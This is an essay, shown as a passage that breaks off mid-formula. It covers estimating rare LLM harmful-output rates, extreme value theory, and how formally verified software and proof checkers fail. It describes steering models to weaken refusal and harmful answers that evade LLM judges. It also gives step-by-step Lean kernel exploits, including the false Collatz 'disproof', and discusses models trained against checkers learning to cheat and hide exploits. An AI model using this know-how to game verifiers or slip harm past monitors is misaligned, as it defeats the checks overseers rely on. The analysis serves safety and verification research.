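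The researchers first measured how much ordinary testing misses. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the safeguards. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once with its most likely words, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of them. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent.

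Drawing 10,000 answers every time is slow, so they use importance sampling. They make an unsafe copy of the model by steering it, which means changing its internal activity, for example by weakening a pattern associated with refusal. They sample k answers x₁, …, x_k from the copy and calculate

estimated risk = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

h is 1 if an answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities that the original model and the copy, respectively, give that answer. Suppose the original gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy gives it once in 10. In 500 samples from the copy, the answer appears about 50 times, and each appearance counts as p/q, or 0.001, of a failure. The estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. Five hundred samples from the original would most likely contain no harmful answer.

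In the experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for similar accuracy. The estimate is right on average as long as the steered copy can give every answer the original can. But if the steering encouraged one kind of harmful answer, so that the copy rarely gives another kind, a few hundred samples will usually miss the second kind and the estimate will be too low.

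Angell and colleagues also forecast the risk from new queries. They had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests and randomly put 30 percent of the resulting 7,725 queries in a test set. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a higher risk is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

The forecasts matched the other 70 percent well. This was an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted, since it uses the observed distribution and no tail curve. For any τ above the highest risk in the test set, F(τ) is 1, so the forecast is zero. The random split also seems to have been by paraphrase, in which case nearly every "new" query closely resembled others in the test set.

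Both methods assume that test queries come from the same distribution as the queries people will send. This assumption matters because rewording a query can greatly change its risk. For Microsoft's Phi-4, one request about spreading xenophobia had a risk of about one in a million, and a harmless-looking paraphrase raised it to 19 percent.

### What breaks the extrapolation

Extrapolation fails most seriously when a second mechanism can cause catastrophes but doesn't appear in the record. Suppose the robot's brakes fail once in a million deliveries, and half of those failures end in a collision. There is a 99 percent chance that ten thousand trial deliveries include no brake failure, so the curve describes only how the robot steers around people with working brakes. With ξ = 0, the estimate is 2 collisions in 100 billion deliveries, while brake failures alone cause 50,000. A better fit wouldn't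 help, because the close passes contain no information about brake failures.

Something like this may have happened in Venezuela. Süveges and Davison suggest that the rainfall was a mixture of a common light-tailed type, which dominated the upper part of the record, and a rarer heavy-tailed type, which occasionally produced enormous totals. *Dragon-kings* (2012), a review of extreme events that arise differently from the smaller events around them, describes a later analysis in which the same two statisticians assigned the 1999 storm to a type with long rainy spells and a heavy tail, and the other large rainfalls to local convection. The rainfall record at least contained some rain of the dangerous type, but a robot company may have no brake failures to study.

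A fitted curve, like a count of failures, becomes less reliable when conditions change. Some users of language models deliberately change their queries once they learn what works, and Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts against such changes.

A threshold can also be too low. If the engineers counted every pass within 60 centimeters, most of the data would reflect the width of the sidewalk, and the fitted curve would extend that effect to the point of contact. More data would then shrink the confidence interval around the wrong answer.

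Finally, the measured quantity may be unrelated to the catastrophe. For example, the distance to people's feet has nothing to do with whether an ambulance is blocked. The language model studies depend on a person or program recognizing harm. Angell and colleagues use other language models as judges and note that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harm that evades detection. An undetected harmful answer would enter the formula as h = 0, and no amount of sampling would correct the error.

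### What the data can check

Defenders of extreme value theory can reply that its assumptions are few and partly testable. Many different processes lead to the same family of curves, so analysts don't have to know how a storm forms to estimate how large it might be. Belzile and Davison find that inference from block maxima is generally robust to mild errors in the model, but that threshold methods can be badly biased.

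On this view, Venezuela is a case against careless use of extreme value theory. Coles and Pericchi blame a "naïve use" of the techniques for creating a false sense of security, and their own model is based on the same theory. The theory did not require the Gumbel assumption, so the analysts could have dropped it.

Intervals that reflect asymmetric uncertainty also help. Belzile and Davison refitted the Maiquetía record up to November 1999, using 142 days with more than 27 millimeters of rain. They estimated the median of the largest daily total in 50 years at 148 millimeters, with a 95 percent interval from 109 to 247. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it, so a conventional "plus or minus" would have understated how high the median could be. The interval covers only uncertainty about the median, though, and the largest daily total in a single 50-year period can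 exceed its upper limit.

Some of the assumptions can be tested directly. Süveges and Davison look at the gaps between exceedances and compare two calculations of how much information the gaps carry, which should agree if the model is right. In a century of summer temperatures from Neuchâtel, Switzerland, the test detected problems between about 1935 and 1970, roughly when average temperatures were shifting. It did so at the threshold one would choose from the usual plots. A test like this could help the robot company detect that its streets are changing or that its threshold is too low.

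These tests have the least power in the cases where the company most needs them. Süveges and Davison's test becomes conservative with fewer than about 80 exceedances, and it can't detect a mechanism that has left no trace in the data. In the Venezuelan data, it ruled out many thresholds but could not distinguish between return periods of 600 years and 30 million years.

A stronger check is to forecast what a larger sample will contain and then collect it, as Jones and colleagues did. This is possible for language models because researchers can easily run many queries, and it supports forecasts one or two orders of magnitude beyond the test sample. Their longest forecasts covered three orders of magnitude. A billion queries is four orders of magnitude beyond 90,000, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. Hydrologists can't easily run this check, because testing a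 forecast of one storm in 130 years would take centuries of rain in an unchanged climate.

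## Where do failures of formally verified software come from?

A proof doesn't need a record of past behavior, as a fitted tail curve does. If engineers have proved that the delivery robot's software never commands more than 6 kilometers per hour and the robot still speeds, the fault must lie outside the reasoning they checked.

The proved code here is the speed controller, perhaps a few thousand lines. The specification is the rule "never command more than 6 kilometers per hour", written in a formal language. The trusted computing base is the unproved software and hardware that must work for the theorem to apply to a running robot: the proof checker, the compiler that turns the code into machine instructions, the operating system and the processor. The environment is everything the controller deals with, such as the wheels, the sensors and the slope of the street.

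A vehicle whose software has been formally verified to obey a speed limit can still go too fast. The specification may limit the commanded speed when the engineers cared about the actual speed, the compiler may have mistranslated the limit, or somebody may have fitted larger wheels than the software assumes.

### Specifications that a useless program can meet

Suppose a programmer has to write a function that sorts a list of numbers, and the specification is that the output must be in ascending order. A function that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order. If the programmer also requires the output to be as long as the input, a function that returns only zeros will pass. A proper specification has two conditions:

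1. Each number in the output is at most as large as the next one.
2. Every number occurs in the output exactly as often as in the input.

No useless output meets both conditions, but they don't limit how long the function can take to run. Sorting is easy to specify because everyone agrees on what it means. Nobody knows how to write the second condition for "the robot doesn't cause trouble in town".

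Even small everyday functions can be hard to specify. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) discusses leftpad, which adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given width. Several people have proved versions of it correct, but their theorems are about the number of characters as the program counts them, while users want columns that line up on the screen. A Hebrew letter with several marks counts as several characters but takes up the space of one, so it gets too little padding. Proving the property users want would mean dealing with Unicode, whose core specification is 1,243 pages long, and with the reader's choice of font.

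Errors in real specifications can go unnoticed for years. Amazon's cloud division had verified a C library of 13 data structures with 169 small proofs. The proofs used bounded model checking, in which a tool searches all inputs up to some size for one that violates the specification. Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year moving these proofs to other tools. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) lists six errors they found in the specifications and their supporting code, several of them at least two years old, and one fault in library code that the original proofs had bypassed.

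In simplified form, one of the faulty checks ran only if a number was both less than b − 5 and at least b + 5, which is impossible, so the check never ran. Another was meant to confirm that a multiplication function detects when its result is too large to store, but it tested whether the sum of the inputs was too large instead of their product. To save computing time, the engineers had limited one of the two inputs to zero or the largest possible value, and for those inputs the wrong test happens to give the right answer. Amazon then corrected the test, but its verification tool replaces the library's multiplication function with a built-in one, so the corrected proof still didn't examine any code that the library runs.

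The six errors don't seem to have hidden any bugs in the library, but they made the evidence that the library was correct weaker than Amazon's engineers thought. After the first report, the company reviewed all its proofs of this kind and fixed numerous other problems.

A specification can also omit something that its users take for granted. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In such systems, several servers keep copies of the same data and have to stay consistent even if messages get lost or a server crashes. In more than eight months, the researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and testing it with a fuzzer, a program that supplies unusual or damaged inputs.

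Two of the 16 bugs were in specifications. IronFleet contains code that stops the servers from carrying out the same request twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled it by changing seven lines, and the system still passed verification, even though it could now repeat a request such as a bank transfer. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this gap in the specification and didn't consider it a bug.

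### Faults in the code around the proof

Eleven of the other bugs were in what Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, the unproved code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Nine of the eleven made servers crash or hang. Verdi's shim layer relied on each client request arriving in one piece, and crashed if one didn't. Verdi also discarded its old copy of the data before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps destroyed both. Chapar applied an update again if the network delivered it twice.

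The last three bugs were in the verification tools. If the program that searches for proofs crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that verification had succeeded, even for a program that asserted something false. The copy of that program supplied with IronFleet did crash, because the package mixed 32-bit and 64-bit files. (Errors in a proof checker's own reasoning are a separate problem.)

The researchers looked for bugs in the protocols, the intricate rules the servers use to coordinate, and found none. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs. Of the 555 reports, 12 concerned protocols, with at least one from each system. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems have many more features and users.

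Compilers show a similar pattern over a longer period. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that, if it successfully compiles a program that avoids operations C leaves undefined, the assembly code behaves as the source code does. A 2011 study tested 11 compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, and reported more than 325 bugs. Fonseca and colleagues count 11 of those in CompCert. The ones that silently produced wrong code were in its unverified front end, which reads the source code. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end, and six CPU-years of testing found no program that the development version translated wrongly.

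Eleven years later, *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reviewed the problems found in CompCert and two modified versions. None were in the verified parts. Most were in the last step, where unverified code expands instructions and prints them as text. One modified version printed "and" for "nand", which gives the opposite result. A routine for copying memory silently produced wrong code on four families of processors. These are the sort of mistakes that anyone can make in a long and tedious list of cases. The review found no miscompilation caused by the tool that converts CompCert's proofs into a running program, which is one of the more exotic risks that researchers in the field pay a lot of attention to.

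The review also describes errors that had done no damage yet. CompCert's specification was wrong about which registers (the processor's small storage slots) some instructions overwrite. The compiler happened not to keep anything important in those registers, but a programmer could have added a common optimization, proved the new version correct and released a compiler that generates wrong code.

#### The attack on lean-zip

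Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library, together with proofs that it works. They used Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. One of the main theorems is that, for any data smaller than a gigabyte and any compression level,

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

Two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy this property, but the agents proved other properties of the compression code too.

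*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes a blogger's attempt to break lean-zip in April 2026. The blogger deleted all the theorems and documentation, in case knowing about the proofs made Claude give up early, and then had Claude look for bugs in the remaining code. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on tasks such as decompressing data and opening archives, and wrote 48 files modeled on past attacks on zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory errors in the verified application code, but it did find an overflow in the Lean runtime and a way to crash the part of lean-zip that opens archives.

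The runtime is the C++ code that every Lean program needs in order to run. To store n bytes, it requests 24 + n bytes of memory. The computer keeps that sum as a 64-bit number, which starts again from zero at 2⁶⁴, like a car's odometer. For the largest possible n,

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the computer stores as 23

The runtime therefore reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them. A 156-byte ZIP file is enough to trigger the overflow, which affected every version of Lean 4 to date.

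The crash had a simpler cause, in a part of lean-zip that nobody had proved anything about. To open an archive, lean-zip read the size of the contents from the file's header and requested that much memory, so it ran out when a 156-byte file's header gave the size as several exabytes. The ordinary unzip program checks the stated size first.

The compression theorems don't fully explain the clean result for the verified code. Claude, which didn't know that the code was verified, credited Lean's type system with ruling out many memory errors. The tools mostly detect crashes and memory errors, so the experiment was a weak test of whether lean-zip ever returns the wrong data.

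### Assumptions about the outside world

One of Verdi's bugs occurred in code generated from a verified function. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function that listed its missing requests ran out of stack memory and crashed the server that was helping it catch up. The function was mathematically correct, but the proof didn't cover how much memory it would use. CompCert's proof likewise assumes that a program can always allocate more memory.

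Most specifications also leave out timing. In cryptography, an attacker can sometimes work out a secret key from how long a calculation takes. Modern processors add to the problem by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early, which can leave traces that other programs detect. Amazon's library contains hand-written processor instructions to defend against such attacks. One of the tools that Priya and colleagues used could not analyze these instructions, so they skipped the affected proofs for that tool.

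Joining two verified programs can create a new assumption. The seL4 operating system kernel, the core program that controls access to a computer's hardware, has a machine-checked proof of its C code. Monniaux and Boulmé quote the kernel's lead designer, Gernot Heiser, who argues against compiling it with CompCert, a formally verified C compiler. The two proofs use different logics, and he can't be certain that they make the same assumptions about the meaning of C. He considers it safer to use an ordinary compiler and check its output afterwards.

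An assumption about the environment is especially hard to notice if the tests share it. In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) audited the payment software he had built for his own restaurant. AI models wrote the payment code and did the auditing. They described the software and the card processor in a formal model, and a checker explored every state the model could reach. The audit found seven gaps in how the software handled failures, and emulated payments reproduced three of them.

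The emulator, a program that imitates the card processor's service, also had a fault. It had the same wrong format for one of the processor's responses as the software did, so no number of emulated payments would have exposed the error. A single test against the processor's own test service revealed it. Because of the error, a whole recovery procedure could never run in the live system.

### How much of the program did anyone prove?

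A buyer who reads that a product is "formally verified" may not know which parts the proofs cover. This was the subject of a 2026 public dispute about libcrux, a cryptographic library from Cryspen. In November 2025 a user had reported that the same input gave different keys and signatures on two kinds of computer. The cause was an unverified substitute for an instruction that some processors lack. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) criticized Cryspen for fixing the bug without announcing it, and listed four more defects in the company's libraries. One was a message counter that returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, which could let an attacker read encrypted text. The post describes all four as ordinary mistakes that formal verification isn't designed to catch.

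In its reply, *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Cryspen listed what it takes on trust, including its proof framework, compilers and any unverified code it depends on, and acknowledged that parts of libcrux have no proof yet. It also wrote that nobody had so far found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", disputes that claim.

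The next findings were closer to the proofs. Symbolic Software (2026) reported that libcrux violated the standard for a new type of digital signature in two ways, including a security check that had no effect. Cryspen fixed both by March 4. Symbolic Software also reported a false axiom, a statement that the proof checker accepts without proof, beneath the proofs for one family of processor instructions. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides strongly with the critics, counts nine of thirteen vulnerabilities in unverified code and four inside the verified boundary. It also quotes a Cryspen co-founder admitting that "we did not do great with these advisories". Cryspen's *Security Policy* now promises public advisories for all releases with bug fixes.

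The two sides disagree partly about where the trusted computing base ends. Axioms are assumed without proof, so Cryspen could reasonably count a false one as an error in the trusted computing base. This makes little difference to a customer, because a proof that depends on a false axiom is not evidence that the code is correct, although the code may still be correct.

The SP1 Hypercube case is easier to judge because someone examined each theorem. SP1 Hypercube imitates a processor and produces a cryptographic certificate that it ran a program correctly. In October 2025 its developer, Succinct Labs, and the security firm Nethermind announced that they had verified 62 of its instructions against the official definition of RISC-V, an open processor design. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, reports what the published files contained.

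| State of the proof | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 51 |
| Correct, but assumes away some valid inputs | 1 |
| Contradictory assumptions, so it proves nothing | 1 |
| Unfinished | 2 |
| Unfinished, with the wrong specification | 4 |
| No theorem | 3 |

The contradictory assumptions came from a copying error that required the same number to be both 0 and 1. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the proof checker accepted the theorem. After correcting the error, the auditors could easily prove the intended theorem, so the instruction had worked all along. The four wrong specifications described loading one byte from memory, but the instructions load two or four.

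The theorem that excluded some inputs by assumption did hide a bug. It concerned a jump instruction that should add two numbers and then set the last binary digit of the sum to zero. SP1 left out the second step. The theorem assumed that the sum was divisible by 4, in which case the last digit is zero anyway, so it was true but didn't cover the inputs on which SP1 failed. The assumption was noted in a comment in the file, with its proof left for later. SP1's failure on that instruction's test, one of 64 in a standard suite, revealed the bug. The bug could crash SP1 but not make it certify a false result, and compilers almost never produce jumps that trigger it. Succinct has since fixed it.

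### Do the bugs disappear or move?

Verification eliminates some failures. Testers who searched hard found no protocol bugs in the three distributed systems and no errors in CompCert's verified parts. Fonseca and colleagues suggest this is because a single mistake in verified code is not enough to violate the specification's intended meaning, as it would be in ordinary code. Another mistake, in the specification or the tools, must also happen to hide it.

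Suppose one function in 100 contains a bug and one specification in 30 has a flaw that would hide it. If these mistakes are independent, only one function in 3,000 has a hidden bug. But the people who write specifications often share the programmers' misunderstandings, as in the restaurant's emulator. At worst, every misunderstanding that causes a bug is also in the specification, and the proof removes none of these bugs.

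The bugs that remain are mostly in the parts the proof assumes are correct, as one would expect if verification relocates doubt. Relocating it can still be worthwhile. In the distributed systems, the specification, shim layer and auxiliary tools typically came to a few hundred lines, which an engineer can test far more thoroughly than a whole system.

The benefit of verifying part of a system depends on what share of the bugs occur in that part. Of the 555 bug reports for unverified systems, 2 percent concerned protocols and 70 percent concerned management tools and storage. A perfect proof of the protocols would have left 98 percent of the reported bugs in place, although a protocol bug may do more damage than most.

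The pattern also reflects where researchers looked. Fonseca and colleagues excluded the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier from their study. None of the bug hunts was designed to find cases like that of the festival robots, in which a program causes harm while meeting a specification everyone had approved.

Finally, the studies count bugs, not the probability of harm. One of Verdi's bugs appears when a request arrives in two pieces, and another only when a server is half a million requests behind, yet each counts as one bug. For lean-zip, the rule of three would put the chance of a memory error in the verified code below about 3 in 100 million per run, if the inputs are independent and like the ones the fuzzers tried. That bound doesn't cover inputs chosen by an attacker, and a single 156-byte file triggered the error in the runtime.

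## Can the proof checker itself be wrong?

Proof checkers have bugs, and in 2026 people working with AI models found many of them. A bug in the checker can let through a proof of anything, whereas a mistake in a specification affects only one theorem. But triggering a checker bug usually takes very strange input, so the danger depends mostly on who wrote the proof and why.

### What a kernel does

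Lean and Rocq are proof assistants, programs that help people write proofs and then check them. CompCert's proof is written in Rocq, which used to be called Coq. Most of a proof assistant reads notation, searches for missing steps and fills in details. Mistakes in this part are safe because it hands every finished proof to a smaller part, the kernel, which checks each step against the rules of the logic. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, wrote in his 2026 slides that "you only need to trust the small kernel."

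A small kernel is easier to read and has less code that could contain a bug. The kernel of HOL Light, an older system, is about 500 lines long. Lean's is much larger, partly because it handles inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build a value.

In Lean, a proposition is a type, and a proof of it is a value of that type. False is a type with no values. A proof that False implies some claim has to cover every value of False, and there are none, so False implies every claim. If a bug allows even one value of False, every claim therefore has a short proof, and so does its negation. Similarly, in arithmetic, someone who has proved 0 = 1 can multiply both sides by the delivery robot's speed and conclude that the robot is standing still.

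A flaw that lets a system prove something false is called a soundness bug. Hanson (2026) posted a possible example on Lean's chat forum in January 2026. He relabeled −4,294,967,296 as a natural number and inserted it directly into Lean's records. Lean then proved both that this number was not at most 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 and that it was not greater. With one more line, Hanson used that contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. He wasn't sure this counted as a soundness bug, since he had deliberately given Lean a malformed number.

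### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, as did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

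The flaw was in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. A folder on a computer, for example, could be defined as a name together with a list of folders. This type is nested because "folder" appears inside another type, "list". De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026) and a test page, Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, explain how the exploit worked:

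1. The kernel replaces the nested part with an auxiliary type, a special-purpose copy of "list of folders", and checks the copy.
2. Some types take an argument that none of their data uses, called a phantom parameter. It is as if every list type came with a label that no list ever stored. This argument disappears from the copy, so the kernel never checked it.
3. Kumar's proof put a malformed expression there. The expression tried to read a field belonging to one data structure from a value of an unrelated one. Two expressions with the same hash, a numerical fingerprint, helped to disguise it.
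4. The resulting type made it possible to construct a value of False, and the "disproof" of Collatz followed from that.

Nanoda did check the phantom argument, but it had a different bug. When an expression read a field of a structure, nanoda didn't verify the structure's name, so it accepted the malformed expression that Lean's kernel had never checked. If either bug had been absent, one of the two checkers would have rejected the proof.

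Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, so only an out-of-date nanoda accepted the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suspects that models had become good enough to find this kind of bug.

On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a small proof of False and reported it. Within an hour, Lean's developers pushed a fix that makes the kernel check arguments to phantom parameters. They released the fix in version 4.32.2 (*Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, Lean Language Reference). *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) uses the same flaw to prove 0 = 1, and Lean's audit command reported that the proof depended on no axioms.

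### Other bugs that AI helped to find

Before Kumar's discovery, an AI-assisted search in March had already found seven proofs of False in Rocq. Some Rocq bugs disclosed in 2026 didn't require a program to tamper with the system. Rocq checks that every recursive function eventually stops, because a function that calls itself forever could "prove" anything. Vasilev (2026), in *CVE-2026-72705 rocq*, describes how this check failed if a function passed itself to a second recursive function. Ordinary definitions could then produce False, with no axioms or unsafe settings. Rocq 9.2.0 fixed this in March, but Fedora Linux didn't ship a fixed version until October. Another proof of False, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-72714*, had no fix in August.

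Comparator checks a Lean proof in isolation from the code that produced it, and lean4lean is a Lean checker written in Lean.

| Published in 2026 | Who found it | What went wrong | What caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 22 | Patrick Hulin, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | A program running alongside the kernel could get False accepted | Comparator |
| July 25 | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | The kernel skipped phantom parameters | An up-to-date nanoda |
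| September 14 | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | Whether two expressions counted as equal depended on earlier questions | Nanoda |
| September 14 | Selsam, as above | The kernel treated an unclear type as "not a proposition" instead of rejecting it | Not nanoda; lean4lean probably |
| September 14 | Selsam, as above | A 32-bit counter overflowed on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime |

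The first row comes from the release notes for *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* and the last three from those for *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)*. *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* listed twelve changes to the kernel. Five fixed definite soundness problems, including Hulin's and Kumar's, and two of those problems could get past comparator if it used only Lean's own kernel.

It is unclear how much the AI did by itself, because the release notes credit a person and a model together and don't describe how much the person steered. Kumar was an expert who had co-written a verified proof checker. The security firm Trail of Bits had less of a plan. It was testing a code-review skill for GPT-5.6 when it found a flaw in one of Lean's text functions, outside the kernel, and turned it into another invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026)).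 After Selsam reported the bug involving equal expressions, an OpenAI agent built two different exploits from the report. These cases are good evidence that experts with strong models find kernel bugs quickly, but weaker evidence about what models do unprompted.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate attacks

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest proofs, whose writers want a valid proof but may make mistakes, from malicious proofs, whose writers try to mislead the reader or exploit the system. It classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

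These bugs are much less likely to affect proofs written in good faith. Ordinary Lean code can't pass Kumar's malformed expression to the kernel, because the part of Lean that reads source files checks the argument and rejects it. His proof used a program to send the expression straight to the kernel, and it also needed two expressions with matching hashes. A mathematician formalizing a textbook won't do that by accident. The three September bugs also required deliberately built input. Ordinary definitions could trigger Vasilev's Rocq bug, but they had to define a type equal to its own negation, which people don't write by mistake either.

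Someone who stumbles on a kernel bug would also have to be proving a false theorem for the bug to make the conclusion wrong. If the theorem is true, only the proof is wrong. Once developers repair the kernel, a project can recheck all its old proofs with the new version, as Brossard recommends. The repaired kernel should reject any proof that relied on the bug. For engineers who wrote the robot's speed-limit proof themselves and want it to be right, a kernel bug is a much smaller worry than the robot having larger wheels.

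Training a model to write proofs by rewarding whatever the checker accepts amounts to a search for gaps in the checker. Years of honest proofs without trouble are weak evidence of how reliable the checker will be on that model's proofs, just as ordinary queries don't predict what attackers will type into a language model. Brossard quotes de Moura as saying of the Collatz bug, "This is going to keep happening."

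### What each remedy takes on trust

A second kernel is a very good defense against accidents, since two kernels that err independently will almost never accept the same bad proof. But an attacker can target both. If finding a usable bug takes a week per kernel, defeating both may take only two weeks, provided that the attacker can fit both exploits into one proof. Combining them was easy with Collatz because Lean's kernel ignored the phantom argument, so Kumar's proof could fill it with something nanoda would accept.

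Kernels can also share a mistake. Nanoda and Lean's kernel both accepted Selsam's proof about the unclear type. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its code for inductive types was ported from the official kernel. The Lean Kernel Arena, a site that runs many checkers on the same tests, includes *Checker "nanobruijn"* and *Checker "sonanoda"*, both modified copies of nanoda, so counting checkers overstates the number of independent checks. Rerunning the same kernel doesn't help. In *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, official kernels with the bug rebuilt the same faulty rule each time they rechecked the proof, while kernels that constructed the rule independently rejected it.

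In Rocq, too, a second checker catches some errors but misses others. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* describes a false proof that passes Rocq's built-in audit but fails its standalone checker, coqchk. But Rocq's list of critical bugs, *critical-bugs.md*, includes an error that both the kernel and coqchk accept.

More fundamentally, Lean lacks a complete written definition of its logic for kernels to agree with. It isn't settled whether a correct checker should accept or reject the input in *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"*. Disagreements between kernels are still useful because each one suggests that somebody has made a mistake.

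A smaller kernel leaves less to get wrong, though Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post about the Collatz proof, notes that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too. Breitner's lean-inductive-models works toward a simpler core for Lean by translating complicated inductive types into simpler ones that a checker with fewer rules can verify. It caught both of the OpenAI agent's exploits, but users would still have to trust the simpler checker.

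Developers can also prove the kernel itself correct. Candle, which Kumar co-wrote, is a version of HOL Light with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only what its logic allows. Kumar's company uses Candle, so making Lean look bad was also good publicity for the company. Trusting Candle's proof still requires trusting the proof assistant that checked it and the hardware. Mario Carneiro and others are trying to verify lean4lean in Lean, and nested inductive types are among the last parts they have to formalize. If Lean checks a proof about its own kernel, a bug in the kernel could in principle affect that check too. The logic also has to be consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency.

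Isolation addresses a different kind of attack. With comparator, the user writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. The tool builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it as plain data, and confirms that it proves the same statement from permitted axioms. It then checks the proof with the kernel. This defeats Hulin's exploit, which had to run in the same process as the kernel, but not Kumar's, which survived the export. Reservoir's *Comparator* lists what the user must still trust, including the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware. With nanoda switched on, the user must also trust that at least one of the two kernels is correct, but neither was correct for Collatz in the versions Kumar used.

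None of this helps if the statement is wrong. Suppose a challenge is to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and the solver has to define the answer. The solver can define it as "the Riemann hypothesis" and trivially prove that the hypothesis is true exactly when the answer is. Every kernel will rightly accept this proof, so somebody has to read the definition to notice that the proof doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true.

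People who read proofs may or may not be the best defense. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* (2026), two formal-methods programmers, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on the question. Max wins if, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof passes comparator and survives at least 48 hours of attention from two experienced Lean programmers. He expects models trained against Lean to learn to cheat and to hide it well. Thomas also expects cheating but thinks that exploits look odd when someone examines them from several angles. For instance, writing out Kumar's malformed declaration as ordinary source code immediately produces an error. He worries more about size, because a model can hide a small exploit in millions of lines that nobody will read.

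## What does a worst-case guarantee for a neural network or controller cover?

Even a flawless proof checker can only confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. When engineers prove something about a moving machine, or about a neural network that reads camera images, their most important assumption is usually the uncertainty set U, the range of conditions that the proof has to cover. A worst-case guarantee has the form

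for every disturbance d in U, the system stays in the safe set S

A worst-case guarantee covers a set of conditions, U, which might include levels of tire grip, gusts of wind or small changes to an image. The guarantee holds for every combination of conditions in U, including those nobody tested, and engineers don't need to know how likely any of them is. It doesn't apply outside U. Many such guarantees also have a time limit. For example, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) defines safety as having no reachable unsafe state within a fixed period.

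### Braking on a slippery sidewalk

Suppose the delivery robot travels at 6 kilometers per hour, or v = 1.67 meters per second, and brakes when it detects an obstacle 1 meter ahead. It takes 0.2 seconds to react. If μ is the grip of its tires, meaning the largest braking force divided by the robot's weight, and g is 9.81 meters per second squared, its stopping distance is

0.2v + v²/(2μg)

The engineers assume that μ is at least 0.3. At 0.3 the robot stops in 0.81 meters, and more grip only shortens the distance, so they have proved that it stops in time for every μ in U.

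| Grip μ | Stopping distance | In U? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.54 m | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.81 m | Yes |
| 0.25 | 0.90 m | No, but the robot still stops in time |
| 0.05 (ice) | 3.2 m | No, and the robot hits the obstacle |

The figure of 0.3 came from the engineers, and nothing in the proof supports it.

The formula also assumes level ground. On a 10-degree downhill slope, a robot with a grip of 0.3 needs 1.5 meters to stop, so it hits the obstacle even though its grip is in U. A condition can therefore fall outside a guarantee because it is too extreme, or because nobody made it a variable. Engineers can fix the first problem by widening a variable's range, but only for variables they have thought of.

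### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

A robot that keeps speeding up and slowing down needs a guarantee for its whole trip. A barrier certificate provides one by means of a function h of the robot's state, such as its position and speed. Someone has to check two things:

1. h is negative in every unsafe state.
2. If h is zero or more now, it is still zero or more after the next step, for every disturbance in U.

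A robot that starts with h at zero or more can then never reach an unsafe state. In the braking example, let s be the distance to the obstacle and ignore the reaction time. A suitable function is

h = s − v²/(2 · 0.3 · g)

This is the distance left over after a stop with the least grip in U. While the robot brakes with deceleration a, s shrinks at rate v and the braking distance shrinks at rate va/(0.3g), so h changes at the rate

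v · (a/(0.3g) − 1)

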